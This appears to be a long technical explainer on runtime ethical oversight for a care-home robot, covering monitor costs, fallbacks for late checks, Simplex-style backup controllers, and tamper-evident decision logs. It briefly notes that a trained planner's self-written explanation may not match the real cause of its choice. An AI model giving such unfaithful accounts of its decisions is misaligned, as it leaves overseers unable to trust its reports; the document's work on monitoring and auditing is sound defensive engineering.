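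The 2020 version of RTLola could not create a new copy of a rule for each new person or object. *A Tutorial on Stream-based Monitoring* (2025) develops a specification that can follow any number of nearby drones, but if that number has no upper limit, nobody can calculate the maximum memory in advance. A care home knows how many residents it has, so it can write a separate copy of the rule for each one and still guarantee a memory limit.

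Copilot generates C code. According to *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)* (2026), the code stores each signal's recent values in a fixed-length array and overwrites the oldest value when a new one arrives. The array is as long as the history the rule needs. For the nurse rule, a programmer could store 3,000 past values, or could define a counter that needs only its own previous value and goes up by one at each step while the request is open. Baumeister and colleagues describe Copilot's monitors as running in constant time and constant memory. An engineer needs these properties to calculate a worst-case time.

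Hebballi and colleagues designed a monitoring chip and tested it in simulation. It would occupy 0.55 square millimetres and check 1.25 billion samples a second. But its time limits can be at most 256 steps long, or 25.6 seconds at ten samples a second. For a five-minute limit, it would have to sample about every 1.2 seconds, fast enough for a drinks queue.

| Tool | Use of resources | Limits on the rules |
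|---|---|---|
| R2U2 on Robonaut2 | 29 percentage points more of the chip's logic, 25 more memory blocks | finite time limits, at most 20 stored results in each queue |
| RTLola on an FPGA (2020) | under 600 bytes, up to 2.1 watts | number of copies of each rule fixed in advance |
| Copilot | fixed time and memory, depending on the rule | length of history fixed in advance |
| Hebballi and colleagues' chip | 0.55 square millimetres | 16 conditions, 16 operators, 256 time steps |

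All these limits are acceptable for rules about glucose, waiting times and requests. The tools don't help to recognise distress, because they start from a number or a yes-or-no value that another program has to supply.

Extra computation also uses energy, but often not much. *RVDebloater* (2026) presents a security monitor for robotic vehicles that adds 3.9% to the processor's work on average. The processor typically accounts for 12% of a vehicle's power use, so total consumption rises by about 0.12 × 3.9% = 0.47%. A light module would have a similarly small effect on a care robot that uses most of its energy for its motors. A large image model that runs all day would use more energy.

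### Messages and recording

On a robot that runs ROS 2, the module receives messages from other programs, and reading or recording them takes time. Bédard and colleagues list reported overheads for several tools that do this. One monitor increased processor use by 15% to 515%, depending on the conditions, and the upper end of that range would leave little of a small board's processing capacity for other programs. Another monitor increased processor use by 30% to 40%. A third tool, which only collects data, delayed messages by 2% to 20%.

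Their own tool, ros2_tracing, has much less overhead. It records when each message leaves and arrives and when each task starts and stops. With every recording point switched on, it delayed a message by 0.0033 milliseconds on average, so a robot that sent 1,000 messages a second would spend about 3.3 milliseconds of each second on tracing.

Bédard and colleagues measured this on a desktop computer, with power saving off and the test program at the highest priority. The delay would be longer on a small, busy board, but it would have to be thousands of times longer to use up the care-home robot's 30 milliseconds.

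Tracing uses little processor time and memory, partly because it leaves out the contents of messages. A trace can show that the planner received a glucose reading at 14:03, but not what the reading was. Bédard and colleagues note that rosbag, the standard ROS tool for recording whole messages, uses significant processor time and memory. The module can avoid much of this use by recording only the values its rules used, such as "glucose low", instead of every camera image.

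### Simulations and large models

Simulating candidate actions costs much more than testing rules. The total time is roughly

number of actions × steps per simulation × time per step.

If the care-home robot compares four-minute deliveries to 20 rooms and updates everyone's position every half-second, as Winfield's robots did in the corridor test, it has to simulate 20 × 480 = 9,600 steps. To finish in 30 milliseconds, the simulator would have about 3 microseconds for each step, which is very little if it has to move several people and check for collisions. The robot could instead make its choice about once a second, as Winfield's ethical robots did, since the order of the queue rarely needs to change faster than that. It could also skip simulating the movements and add up estimated travel times, which takes a few hundred additions.

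A large model is even slower if it has to write out its reasons. At 100 words a second, it could produce three words in 30 milliseconds, not counting the time it takes to read the rules and the scene description. A model too big to run on the robot's own computer would also need a network connection, which can fail.

Some published timings exclude the time a language model takes to respond. *GARV* (2026) measured the part of RoboGuard that checks a robot's plan against formulas written by a language model. In 28 cases, a check took 0.54 milliseconds on average for the original plans and 0.69 for versions with more steps. These figures exclude the language model's time, and each check ran only once, so they don't show how much the time varies between runs. *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (2026) also excludes model response time,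 as well as network time.

The RoboGuard design still suits a slow model, because the model writes a new check only when the scene changes. If that happens once a minute, one answer covers 600 decisions. The module could also consult the model only when the robot commits to a delivery, as with the tests for bias. At two seconds per answer, the robot would wait less than seven minutes a day for 200 deliveries. Neither method helps when the model has to detect a sudden change, such as a resident starting to choke.

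### Testing on the robot's own board

Most of these timings come from computers that a care robot wouldn't carry. *From High-Level Types to Low-Level Monitors* (2026) reports timing and memory tests of a drone monitor on a Mac mini, although the monitor is meant to run on small flight controllers. *Monitoring Unmanned Aircraft* (Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2024) describes a flight test of a cargo drone in which the monitor ran in the ground station. A monitor on the ground can warn a pilot, but the care-home robot has to keep following its rules when the WiFi fails.

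The home can reduce the computing load before it tests anything by postponing checks that don't need to run while the robot is working. *Runtime Verification and Field-based Testing for ROS-based Robotic Systems* (Caldas, Piñera García and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes checks that run during operation from those run afterwards on recorded data. Rules about glucose need to be checked during operation, but the comparison of how promptly the robot serves different groups can run at night while the robot charges.

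The remaining checks should run on the actual board for a full day, with the speech recogniser and planner working as usual. That gives 864,000 decisions instead of 750. If none of the checks is late, the home can be about 95% confident that the average is below three late checks a day, as long as other days are similar and the checks are independent. Busy moments tend to delay several checks in a row, so the test should include the busiest hour, probably lunch. Even if no check is late during the test, the robot still needs a fallback action in case one is late afterwards.

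## What should the robot do when a check cannot finish in time?

When a check can't finish in time, the robot should switch to a fallback action that its developers chose and tested beforehand. The right fallback depends on what the robot is doing. A robot carrying water can stop and wait, but one supporting a resident as she stands up can't let go of her. Fallbacks take time too, so the robot has to start one early enough to complete it.

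### Five possible fallbacks

*Stability of Linear Systems under Extended Weakly-Hard Constraints* (2021) studies controllers that miss deadlines and separates two decisions. The first is what to do with the late computation. A policy called Kill ends it at once, while Skip-Next lets it continue into the next period. The second is what command to send the motors in the meantime, such as the last command again or zero.

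Skip-Next suits the drinks queue, where the robot can still turn round after a slightly late verdict. Kill makes more sense when the situation has changed too much for the verdict to be useful.

For an ethical check, the second decision has at least five possible answers:

| Fallback | Where it works | Where it does harm |
|---|---|---|
| Block the action | A visitor asks for a resident's medical data and can wait a moment | A resident with low glucose waits for her snack |
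| Let the action proceed | The robot is already lowering a resident into a chair | The robot enters a bedroom while somebody is undressing |
| Use a simpler rule set | The robot serves residents with low glucose first, then goes by order of arrival | The short list has no exception for a resident too drowsy to swallow |
| Use a verdict computed in advance | A resident has agreed that her nurse may see her data | She withdrew her consent an hour ago |
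| Ask a remote computer or a person | A resident is unusually quiet and a nurse can look in | A resident is choking while the robot waits for an answer |

Blocking until the check finishes is safe only if the robot can stay stopped, although it is a natural default for software. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (2021) proposes a time limit after which a default sequence of commands takes over. That sequence can end in a standstill only if standing still is safe for the system.

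Looking up a verdict computed in advance is the fastest option. A table of verdicts for every combination of 20 yes-or-no conditions fits in a megabyte, but one for 40 conditions would need about a terabyte. The table doesn't speed up sensing the conditions, so the robot may still have to rely on a stored answer that has not expired.

A remote check needs a local substitute. Metocharaki's *QERRA-v2 Classical* describes an ethics checker that waits up to 800 milliseconds for a server's reply. If no reply arrives, it cancels the request and runs the check on the robot's own processor. The robot does not act until either check returns a score. Metocharaki has tested this only in simulation. Starting both checks at once would be better, since the local result would then be ready when the 800 milliseconds ran out.

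*Physical AI* (2026) discusses remote permissions that expire unless the remote computer renews them. Such a permission must last long enough to allow for slow renewals and still leave time for the fallback. If a permission lasts ten seconds and the robot needs three to stop safely, it must begin stopping after seven seconds without a renewal.

### The reaction budget

A moving robot keeps travelling while it waits for a check to finish. The checks by De Sanctis and colleagues took 76 milliseconds on average and 104 milliseconds at most. At 1 metre per second, a robot would travel 7.6 centimetres during the average check and 10.4 centimetres during the longest, before it began to brake.

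If v is the robot's speed, t the time from the sensor reading to the start of braking, and a the deceleration, the total stopping distance is

d = v·t + v² / (2a).

Braking from 1 metre per second with a gentle deceleration of 1 metre per second squared takes another 50 centimetres. The check is therefore a small part of the total stopping distance, and the robot's speed matters much more.

Suppose the care-home robot is 80 centimetres from the point where it must stop outside a bedroom, and is still checking whether the resident wants privacy. Solving the formula for t gives the time it has left:

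t = d / v − v / (2a).

At 1 metre per second, the robot has 0.3 seconds, which is enough for 70 milliseconds of sensing and planning and a 104-millisecond check, but not for an 800-millisecond wait for a server. At half that speed, it has 1.35 seconds, so the server's answer can arrive in time. Slowing down is therefore a useful fallback. A nurse who takes 20 seconds to reply is too slow at either speed, so the robot should stop outside the door before it asks her.

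*Staleness Deadlines for Motion Plans during Onboard Reasoning* (2026) applies a similar calculation to a robot that keeps moving while a language model reasons about its route. The robot simulates braking at several future times and widens each predicted path to allow for errors in its model of its own motion. It then chooses the latest braking time at which the widened path still avoids walls and pedestrians. The robot adopts a new route from the language model only if it can check the route before that time. Otherwise, it brakes as scheduled.

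This method doesn't require knowing how long the language model might take. A slow ethical check could run the same way. But the method does not cover every possible error, because the robot sets the widening from simulated runs and leaves out a chosen fraction of the worst ones.

### A simple controller in reserve

Run-time assurance is a family of methods for safely using complex software that engineers cannot fully verify. In the Simplex architecture, a well-known example, a complex controller does the normal work, a simple trusted controller stands by, and a decision module switches between them.

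*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) illustrates the idea with a sorting program. A fast program that nobody has proved correct sorts a list while a timer runs, and a small proven program checks the result. If the result is late or wrong, a slow but proven program sorts the list instead. Sha also gives the example of the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated flight controller and a simpler one based on the older 747. While the sophisticated controller is in use, the aircraft should stay within conditions the simpler one can handle.

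*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) emphasises that the simple controller only has to keep the system safe or make it safe again. In the care home, the controller could serve residents with low glucose first and everyone else in order of arrival, without planning efficient routes.

The switch is safe only if it happens while the simple controller can still recover. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, tested this on a wheeled robot that had to stay within a metre of its path. Let A be the set of states from which a simple controller can bring the robot back without leaving that margin. In each control cycle, the decision module predicts the state x′ that the complex controller's next command would produce, and allows the command only if

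x′ ∈ A.

Otherwise the simple controller takes over. It can still recover because the previous command passed the same test, so the robot should still be inside A. This reasoning depends on the prediction. Predicting one control cycle ahead was enough in an idealised simulation, but for realistic motion the team had to work out how far ahead the module needed to predict.

The decision module took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 at worst, less than a tenth of the control period. It was this fast because Jäger and colleagues calculated the safe regions before the robot started and only combined them while it was moving. Recalculating them in each cycle could give the complex controller more freedom, but the safety test might then finish late.

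Sha lists three further properties that engineers must verify. Faults in the complex software must not corrupt the simple controller, the simple controller must run on time, and it must work correctly despite the faults the engineers have planned for. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) addressed the first two in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* by running the controllers in isolated parts of one chip. The neural network ran under a general-purpose operating system, and the safety monitor and backup ran in a protected part suited to real-time work, so the backup could take over when the network missed a deadline. They tested the design on a rover and on a pendulum that falls over unless a motor keeps balancing it. Switching off the motor would have been the wrong fallback for the pendulum.

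Nesti and colleagues warn that switching back and forth between two controllers can itself make a robot unstable. To prevent this, Jäger and colleagues return control only when

V(x) ≤ α·c, with 0 < α < 1.

V(x) measures how far the robot is from its ideal position and heading, and c marks the edge of an inner region where the simple controller reliably reduces that error. Because of the factor α, the robot must be well inside this region before the complex controller resumes.

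None of these tests involved ethical rules, but some ethical rules also have a recoverable region. Suppose a resident with low glucose must get food within five minutes of asking, and a delivery takes four. The decision module must switch to the simple controller within the first minute, while it can still deliver in time, and must not let the planner start a four-minute trip to another room. Other rules allow no recovery after a violation. If the robot reads out a diagnosis in the corridor, no backup can make it private again, so the privacy check must finish before the robot speaks.

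### Waiting for a quiescent state

Even when a verdict arrives on time, it can't always take effect at once. De Sanctis and colleagues require the robot to be in a quiescent state, a stable configuration in which it can safely switch tasks, before its behaviour changes. Being quiescent is separate from behaving ethically. A robot may be standing still when it is about to share data without consent. It may also be following every rule but unable to stop safely, for example while helping a resident out of a chair.

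The time available must therefore cover three stages:

t_check + t_quiescent + t_fallback ≤ t_deadline.

The 76-millisecond average covers only the check, not the time the robot needs to finish its current action. Suppose the robot needs 40 seconds to lower a resident into a chair, and a low-glucose alert arrives from room 3 just after it starts. The robot should finish lowering her before it goes to room 3, so a faster check would barely shorten the delay.

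Finishing the task is a poor fallback if the movement is hurting her. Developers should therefore divide long actions into stages with stable positions between them, and complete the relevant checks before each stage that the robot can't interrupt. If she cries out halfway down, the robot could hold her steady and call a nurse, provided its arms can bear her weight until the nurse arrives.

### Which checks should come first?

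A robot that can't afford every check before every action needs an order of priority. For the care home, a reasonable order is:

| Priority | Check | When it runs | If it is late |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Harm, such as low glucose or a wait of over 30 minutes | every decision | keep supporting anyone who leans on the robot; otherwise slow down and use the simple controller |
| 2 | Consent and privacy | before entering a room or sharing data | stop at the door or withhold the data |
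| 3 | Bias in a single decision | when the robot commits to a delivery | serve medical needs first, then go by order of arrival |
| 4 | Bias across groups | at night, while the robot charges | continue the next night |

This order depends on both how serious a mistake is and how soon it becomes irreversible. A privacy violation can be complete within a second, while a difference between groups builds up over weeks. Of the rehabilitation robot's rules, the one on snacks for low glucose would belong in the first tier and the ban on sharing medical data without consent in the second.

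SLEEC rule notation can already express a fallback for a late action. Under Rule S5, the robot must gently wake a sleeping patient within five minutes, and otherwise alert the nurse. Developers could write fallbacks for late checks in the same form, such as "find out within 0.3 seconds whether the resident wants privacy, otherwise stop at the door".

The obvious objection is that the robot will always skip bias checks first. Overload is also most likely at busy times, when the queue is long and being last is worst for a resident. Suppose the robot makes 200 deliveries a day, 60 of them at lunch, and skips the bias check for all 60. If 10 of the lunch deliveries and 2 of the other 140 are biased, the checked deliveries show a bias rate of 1.4%, while the true rate is 6%.

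The robot can take an extra second to finish the bias check before it leaves, because the check runs only when the robot commits to a delivery and a resident will hardly notice the delay. The nightly comparison can also cover every delivery, including those the robot did not check at the time.

The choice of fallback matters even more. If the robot follows the planner's queue whenever the bias check is late, residents with strong accents lose their protection against bias at lunch. If it uses order of arrival instead, the confidence score does not affect the queue, so skipping the check does not bring the bias back. The 30-minute limit in the first tier also protects these residents from the longest waits without using any information about accents.

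This fallback would not help the deaf resident who can't hear the robot at her door. To catch biases the fallback doesn't remove, the home could reserve some processor time for the third tier, or require a full check on a random tenth of deliveries even at lunch. Either would slow the robot a little when it is busiest. The robot should also record every check it skips, so that nobody mistakes a skipped check for a passed one.

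### Would a faster computer solve the problem?

A faster computer would help with a short list of rules, but it would not let a robot find the morally best plan in every situation. Stenseke (2023), in *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics*, shows why, starting with an imaginary robot that can look up the moral value of any outcome in a single step. To choose one of n actions, it needs n lookups. If it can combine actions into a plan, and each combination may have its own value, it needs

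2ⁿ − 1

lookups, or 15 for four actions. If the order of the actions matters too, four actions already need 64.

Suppose the care-home robot could evaluate a plan in a microsecond. In the 30 milliseconds it has for a check, it could compare all 13,699 ordered plans for up to seven deliveries, but not the 109,600 for up to eight. A computer a thousand times faster would raise the limit only to ten deliveries.

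Real robots have no such lookup and must estimate the consequences of their actions. One common method uses a network of causes and probabilities. Stenseke cites proofs that both exact and approximate calculation in such networks are NP-hard in general. This means no method can solve every case in time that grows only as a fixed power of the problem's size, unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. Stenseke concludes that perfect moral machines are impossible.

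These results assume that the robot must find the best plan, not just a good one, and must handle problems of any size and structure. The count of plans also assumes that a plan's value can't be worked out from the values of its parts. Many practical problems are easier. If every delivery takes four minutes and the harm of waiting grows steadily at a rate that depends on the resident's need, serving the most urgent request first gives the least total harm. The robot then only has to sort the requests, which takes far less than a millisecond even for hundreds of them. Probabilities are also easy to calculate when each event in a network depends only on the one before it.

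Some of Stenseke's other assumptions make the problem easier than it really is, such as that the robot can't repeat an action and that nothing changes while it calculates.

Stenseke also mentions the halting problem. Alan Turing proved that no program can determine, for every other program, whether it will ever finish. A module with a timer doesn't need to determine this for its checks, because it can stop waiting when time runs out.

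Fixed rules avoid most of these difficulties and make the check fast enough because they leave some moral questions unanswered. A module with 23 clauses can determine whether an action breaks one of them, but not whether a better action exists. The people who wrote the rules compared the likely outcomes in advance, with plenty of time but without knowing the situation the robot would be in, so a rule about low glucose can send a snack to someone who can't swallow.

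Brundage (2014), in *Limitations and risks of machine ethics*, argued that machine ethics may make ethical behaviour more likely in some situations but can't guarantee it, because of the nature of ethics, the computational limits of machines and the complexity of the world. Simple rules and trusted backups mainly address the computational limits. They don't settle whether a resident's privacy should outweigh a nurse's worry about her, and they can't cover everything that might happen behind a closed door. Brundage also argued that even a technical solution to machine ethics would not ensure good results for society. In a care home, for example, a fallback that calls the nurse works only if there are enough nurses to answer.

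## What must the log record?

The log must record what the robot sensed, what it intended to do, which rule applied, what it did, and whether any check was late or skipped. Robot recorders already store sensor readings and movements. An oversight module must add the rules and reasons, because the same movement can follow from a good reason or a bad one.

Suppose the resident in room 7, who has a strong accent, waits more than half an hour for water. Camera images and wheel positions show the robot driving past his door several times. They don't show whether the robot missed his request, moved it down the queue because of a low confidence score, or was busy with residents who had low glucose.

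### The ethical black box

Winfield, van Maris and colleagues (2022), in *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots*, published a draft open standard for a robot's equivalent of a flight data recorder. Aircraft have carried such recorders since 1958, and modern ones store more than 1,000 different measurements. The robot version is a device or program that stores time-stamped data about a robot's sensors, movements and decisions. The draft has three types of record:

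- A single "meta data" record identifies the robot, its manufacturer and the person responsible for it.
- A single "data data" record gives the number of stored records and the times of the oldest and newest.
- Many "robot data" records contain the sensor readings, motor commands, battery level, spoken commands and decisions.

The draft suggests recording the robot's movements and short-range sensor readings every two seconds, a camera image every ten seconds, and a user's commands whenever they occur. The recorder holds a fixed number of records, and once it is full, each new record overwrites the oldest. According to *Robot Accident Investigation* (2020), aircraft recorders work the same way and typically cover 17 to 25 hours, while some car recorders cover only 30 seconds. If a care robot keeps working after an incident, it eventually overwrites the evidence, so staff need a simple way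 to copy the log first.

Data may flow only from the robot to the recorder. In Robohub's *Back to Robot Coding part 2* (2021), Winfield writes that the recorder "cannot and must not interfere" with the robot's operation. Otherwise a fault in the recorder could change how the robot treats people.

A strictly one-way flow is hard to achieve. Robohub's *Back to Robot Coding part 3* (2021) describes an early test in which the recorder had to send a simulated robot a short request for data every second. The 2022 draft also suggests that a robot could use its log to answer "Why did you just do that?", but acknowledges that this would break the one-way rule. A care home can avoid the problem by running such functions, and the nightly comparison between groups, on a copy of the log.

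In Robohub's *A draft open standard for an Ethical Black Box* (2022), Winfield called the draft incomplete because it covers only the data and its format, and promised further versions. None seems to have appeared by December 2026. The ethical black box's best-documented uses are in accidents staged by the research project RoboTIPS (2025), with a Pepper care robot in 2022, a toy robot dog in 2023 and a powered exoskeleton in 2024. *AUDITA* (2026) presents a successor to the ethical black box, a record for systems of several AI agents that is designed to attribute causes as well as log events.

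### Gaps in the draft standard

The draft has a field for the robot's decision and the reason for it, but this field is optional, as is nearly everything else in a robot data record. A recorder that stored only the record's size, the time and a checksum would comply. Optional sensor fields make sense because robots have different sensors, but that reason doesn't apply to the decision field, since every robot that needs an oversight module makes decisions.

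An investigator may learn little even from a completed decision field. It contains a four-digit code, whose meaning each manufacturer or operator chooses, and a text that may be empty. In the draft's example, the entry is "0020: obstacle detected", and the fact that the robot is turning left appears only in a comment beside it. An investigator would need the list of codes in use when the entry was logged.

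One record every two seconds is also too slow for the care-home robot, because 19 out of every 20 decisions would not be logged.

The checksum is a short number calculated from the record's contents, and a mismatch shows that the contents have changed. The draft specifies a 64-bit non-cryptographic function, but the field's eight hexadecimal characters hold only 32 bits. Such a checksum is good enough to detect a damaged memory card, but not deliberate changes, because anyone who edits a record can calculate a new checksum for it. A cryptographic function would not solve this on its own, since the editor could recalculate its output too.

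In *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024), volunteers acted out a scuffle and a later fall at work while a recorder stored 12 values a second. A fault kept the muscle-sensor readings out of the log. The other readings suggested that the exoskeleton's wearer had not pushed his colleague, but the investigators could not be confident without the muscle data.

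When the exoskeleton later lost power, all the values went to zero. The investigators correctly took this as a power failure, but noted afterwards that a broken recorder could produce the same zeros. They recommended a "heartbeat", a regular entry showing that the robot is powered up and working. They also found the data hard to read and asked for a tool that could plot it or play it back.

### What the oversight module must add

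Charisi and colleagues argued in 2017 that a robot's black box should record the internal state of its ethical governor. The 2022 draft has no standard field for this, but it allows manufacturers to define extra fields. An oversight module could store its data there until a later draft sets a common format.

| Investigator's question | What the module should record | Standard field in the 2022 draft |
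|---|---|---|
| What did the robot sense? | the readings its rules used, how old they were, and whether each condition was true | for many sensors, but not for conditions |
| What did it intend? | the proposed action and the planner's reason | optional |
| Which rule fired? | the version of the rule set and the clause | none |
| What did it do? | the final action and the resulting movement | optional |
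| Why did it treat people differently? | the reason, the evidence and whether the list permits it | none |
| Was a check skipped? | the time each check took, its deadline, and any check that was late or did not run | none |

Every record should include the rule-set version, because the draft's single meta data record could show the robot's current rules but not the ones it had before an update.

Truth values are easy to log because the rule program by De Sanctis and colleagues already has them as inputs. The module should log all of them, including those that did not affect the result. For the patient who finished the exercises with a sore knee, a log that contained only "default clause: show next exercise" would look normal. If it also contained "physical problem: true", a nurse could find the fault in the rule.

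The last row of the table covers things that should have happened but did not, which *Robot Accident Investigation* calls "unevents". In its fictional example, an assistance robot fails to raise the alarm after an elderly woman falls. The log records no fall, but it shows that the robot kept losing its connection to the sensors in her home. Without the connection data, an investigator might have concluded that the fall detector was working and had found nothing. Skipped checks need their own entries for the same reason.

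*Medical Cyber-Physical Systems Development* (2017) points out that body sensors are unlikely to have enough storage for details of events. The robot should therefore store the glucose reading it received and the time of measurement, rather than rely on the resident's watch to keep them.

### A record for the accent case

Suppose the resident in room 7 asked for water 31 minutes ago and the resident in room 12 asked five minutes ago. The planner wants to serve room 12 because the speech recogniser gave that request a higher confidence score. The home has a rule that anyone who has waited over 30 minutes goes next. Its bias check only flags decisions for a member of staff to review in the evening. The module could write this record:

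```
record:         508514
time:           2026-12-05 14:07:31.4
rule set:       version 12
open requests:  room 7, 31 min, speech confidence 0.60
                room 12, 5 min, speech confidence 0.95
conditions:     low glucose = false
                waited over 30 minutes = true (room 7)
                unclear request = true (room 7)
proposed:       serve room 12
planner reason: higher speech confidence
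clause fired:   W1, serve anyone who has waited over 30 minutes
final action:   serve room 7
differences:    proposed: room 7 later, low confidence
                  (not a permitted reason, flagged)
                final: room 12 later, longer wait in room 7
                  (permitted)
checks:         rules 12 ms, deadline 30 ms
                bias 640 ms, deadline 1000 ms
                late: none; skipped: none
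previous hash:  a41f...09c2
```

A log of final actions alone would have hidden the problem, because the final action was fair. This record shows that the planner still ranks people by confidence score and that the waiting rule corrected the order only after half an hour. The earlier records would show how often the planner had passed over room 7 for the same reason.

This works only if the reason the planner records is what actually caused its choice. If the planner is a trained model that writes its own explanation, that explanation may not match the actual cause. The confidence scores are more reliable evidence, because an investigator can rerun the planner with equal scores to see whether its choice changes. The 2022 draft has a field for the recogniser's text but not for its confidence, so a log that follows the draft could omit the cause of the delay.

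### Detecting changes to the log

A cryptographic hash function H turns data of any length into a short value that serves as a fingerprint. A common one, SHA-256, produces 256 bits, and nobody has published a practical way to find two different records with the same value. In a hash chain, each hash also covers the previous one:

h(i) = H(h(i−1), record i).

If someone at the home deletes the words "low confidence" from record 508,514, the record's hash no longer matches its contents. Calculating a new hash breaks the link with record 508,515, which was linked to the old one, so the person would also have to recalculate every later hash in the log.

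Someone who controls the whole log can do that easily, and the resulting chain would be consistent. The change can be detected only if somebody else has a hash from later in the chain, copied before the edit, because the new chain would have a different value at that point. A match shows that the records up to that point are the same, and in the same order, as when the copy was made. It doesn't show that the records were accurate, since the chain would also preserve a wrong score that the speech recogniser gave a request.

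Li (2026), in *Traceable World State*, tested a hash-chained log on 103 simulated recordings of a humanoid robot. In each recording, Li separately changed a record, deleted one from the middle, swapped two neighbours and duplicated one. The log's checks detected all 412 faults, while checking a plain log only for readable formatting detected none. This comparison slightly favours hash chains because ordinary record numbers would also reveal the deletions, swaps and duplicates. None of the tests involved someone who recalculated the chain, and Li notes that the tests don't show whether the log would detect records missing from the end without an outside copy of the last hash.

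The home should therefore send out the latest hash often. If it sends a copy only once an hour, someone could still rewrite or cut off up to 36,000 decisions. Sending one after each of the day's 200 deliveries takes only 200 × 32 = 6,400 bytes, and the hash itself contains no readable information about residents.

The recipient must be independent. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) points out that the integrity checks on Amazon's cloud logs require trust in Amazon as the operator, and that this trust fails if the operator is a party to the dispute. In a complaint about the drinks queue, both the care home and the robot's manufacturer might want the log to look better, so neither should hold the only copy. *Accountability of Things* (2023) describes a scheme in which a trusted third party stores a small, fixed amount of data for each period, and devices can keep receipts that prove what was in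 one another's logs. Receipts on a second robot would help less if the same home controlled both robots.

When a recorder with circular storage overwrites its oldest records, the first remaining record is linked to one that no longer exists. The recorder has to keep the hash of the last record it erased so that a check can start there.

A hash chain needs little computing power if the software stores the last hash, because it then has to calculate only one new hash for each record. Li's prototype instead rechecked the whole log before adding each record. It took 52 seconds to write 500 records, slightly longer than the 50 seconds the care-home robot takes to produce them. Checking the finished log took about 0.27 milliseconds per record on a fast processor, so checking a full day's 864,000 records would take about four minutes.

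In Li's humanoid test, the chain increased storage by only 1.72% because the records were large, averaging over 12 kilobytes. It added roughly 220 bytes per record, which would increase the size of a 500-byte record by more than 40%. Storing one hash as 32 raw bytes instead of text would increase the size of that 500-byte record by about 6%.

### Recording and replay in ROS 2

ROS 2's *Rosbag2* describes the output of the standard ROS 2 recorder as "simply a file full of timestamped messages". The recorder can save every message or only selected types. For an oversight module, three details matter more than the volume of data.

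Some messages may be missing because the recorder could not keep up. Rosbag2 can report how many it lost of each type, and the log should include these reports. Other programs can also pause the recorder remotely, and it discards any messages that arrive during the pause. If the robot's manager can do this, the log should record each pause where the manager can't edit it. The robot may publish its map or rule-set version only once, when it starts. A recording that begins later won't contain this information unless the recorder repeats those messages at the start of each file, which Rosbag2 does only on request.

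Replay sends the recorded messages through the software again. Rosbag2 can play them in the order it received them or in the order the robot's programs sent them. If a glucose reading left the watch's program just before a decision but reached the recorder just after it, the first order places the reading after the decision and the second places it before. To establish what the planner knew, the log should state which readings it had used. Li's system keeps this record short by numbering every version of the robot's picture of its surroundings, so a decision record can cite a version number instead of copying the whole picture. Replaying the updates reproduced the recorded final state exactly in all 103 cases.

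With stored truth values and the right rule set, an investigator can rerun the rules and confirm that they give the recorded result. The investigator can also run the home's new rules on old decisions to see what they would have changed. Rerunning works less well for a large model, which may give a different answer the second time, so the log must contain the model's original answer, its instructions and its version.

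Some evidence exists only in the robot's working memory and is lost when the power goes off. In *Volatile memory forensics for the Robot Operating System*, Mayoral Vilches, Alzola Kirschgens and colleagues (2018) captured the memory of a simulated robot running the older ROS 1. It showed that one program was still running after being removed from the robot's network, and the command history showed which attack tool was used and when. They had validated their detection method only in a simple scenario. In *CAI* (2025), an AI system examined a mobile robot's ROS software and found that the robot's protective stop zones had been disabled.

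Staff at a care home are unlikely to capture a robot's memory themselves, but they can avoid destroying it. An emergency stop that cut power to the motors but left the computer running would preserve this evidence.

### How much storage the log needs

If the care-home robot writes a 500-byte record for each of its ten decisions a second, a day's log takes

500 × 10 × 86,400 = 432 million bytes, or 432 MB.

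The record for room 7 takes around 700 bytes in words, but short codes for rules and reasons would bring it under 500. One 50-kilobyte camera image a second adds 4.3 GB a day, ten times as much as all the decisions. This table shows how long a 32 GB card would last:

| What the robot records | Per day | Days on a 32 GB card |
|---|---|---|
| decisions only | 0.43 GB | 74 |
| decisions and an image every ten seconds | 0.86 GB | 37 |
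| decisions and an image every second | 4.75 GB | 6.7 |

Less than a week is too short for the accent case, where the pattern builds up over months. The home should give images and decisions separate space, because in a shared circular store the images would overwrite the decisions. Thirty days of decisions would take 13 GB, which leaves room for more than four days of images at one a second. The small set of delivery records needed to compare groups could be kept much longer, within any legal limits.

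*Deploying Robots in Everyday Environments* (Mitrevski, Thoduka and colleagues, 2022) describes other ways to save space in a black box for hospital robots that move beds and trolleys. The black box is a separate Raspberry Pi with a memory card, designed to have its own power supply. Filters ignore changes too small to matter and limit how often each type of data is stored. The robot is meant to copy its data to a central server when it returns to its charging station after a job.

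Filtering the log suits the drinks robot, since most of its decisions only confirm the previous one. The module could write a full record when the decision, a condition or a check's result changes, and a short heartbeat entry otherwise. But somebody has to decide which changes are too small to record. If the filter ignored small differences in confidence scores, it could remove the evidence of a bias that affects choices between options with nearly equal scores.

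### Recording around an event

A robot can also keep recent images in memory and save them only when something happens. ROS Index's *rosbag_snapshot* compares this to a dashboard camera and explains that limited disk space makes constant recording impractical. Rosbag2 has a similar mode, which keeps the last few seconds or megabytes of data and writes them to disk on command.

If the care-home robot saves one image a second only from a minute before an event to a minute after it, each event takes 120 × 50 kB = 6 MB. With 20 events a day, the images take 120 MB a day instead of 4.3 GB, and the card can hold about 58 days of these images and all the decisions.

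Choosing which events should trigger a recording is difficult. Car recorders can use a physical trigger such as an airbag, as *Testing autonomous vehicles and AI* (2024) describes, but an unfair queue produces no such signal. The module could save images when it blocks an action, misses a deadline or flags a decision, but it would save nothing when it fails to detect a problem, and those are the cases an investigator most needs to understand. The ill resident in room 9, who asks for nothing all day, would trigger no recording. Events should therefore control only the images and sound, while the module saves its small decision records continuously.

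A sudden loss of power would also erase the images still in memory. In an accident like the exoskeleton's, images from the minute before the failure would be lost unless the recorder had its own battery and saved them when the robot's power failed.

### The privacy of residents and visitors

A recorder that stores one image a second collects 86,400 images a day from a place where people live. Many of the people in them, such as visitors and other residents' families, have never agreed to be recorded. Commercial robots also collect data other than images alongside their assigned work, including detected people, sounds, and the Bluetooth and WiFi signals of nearby devices, according to an article in the Innovation & Infrastructure Review.

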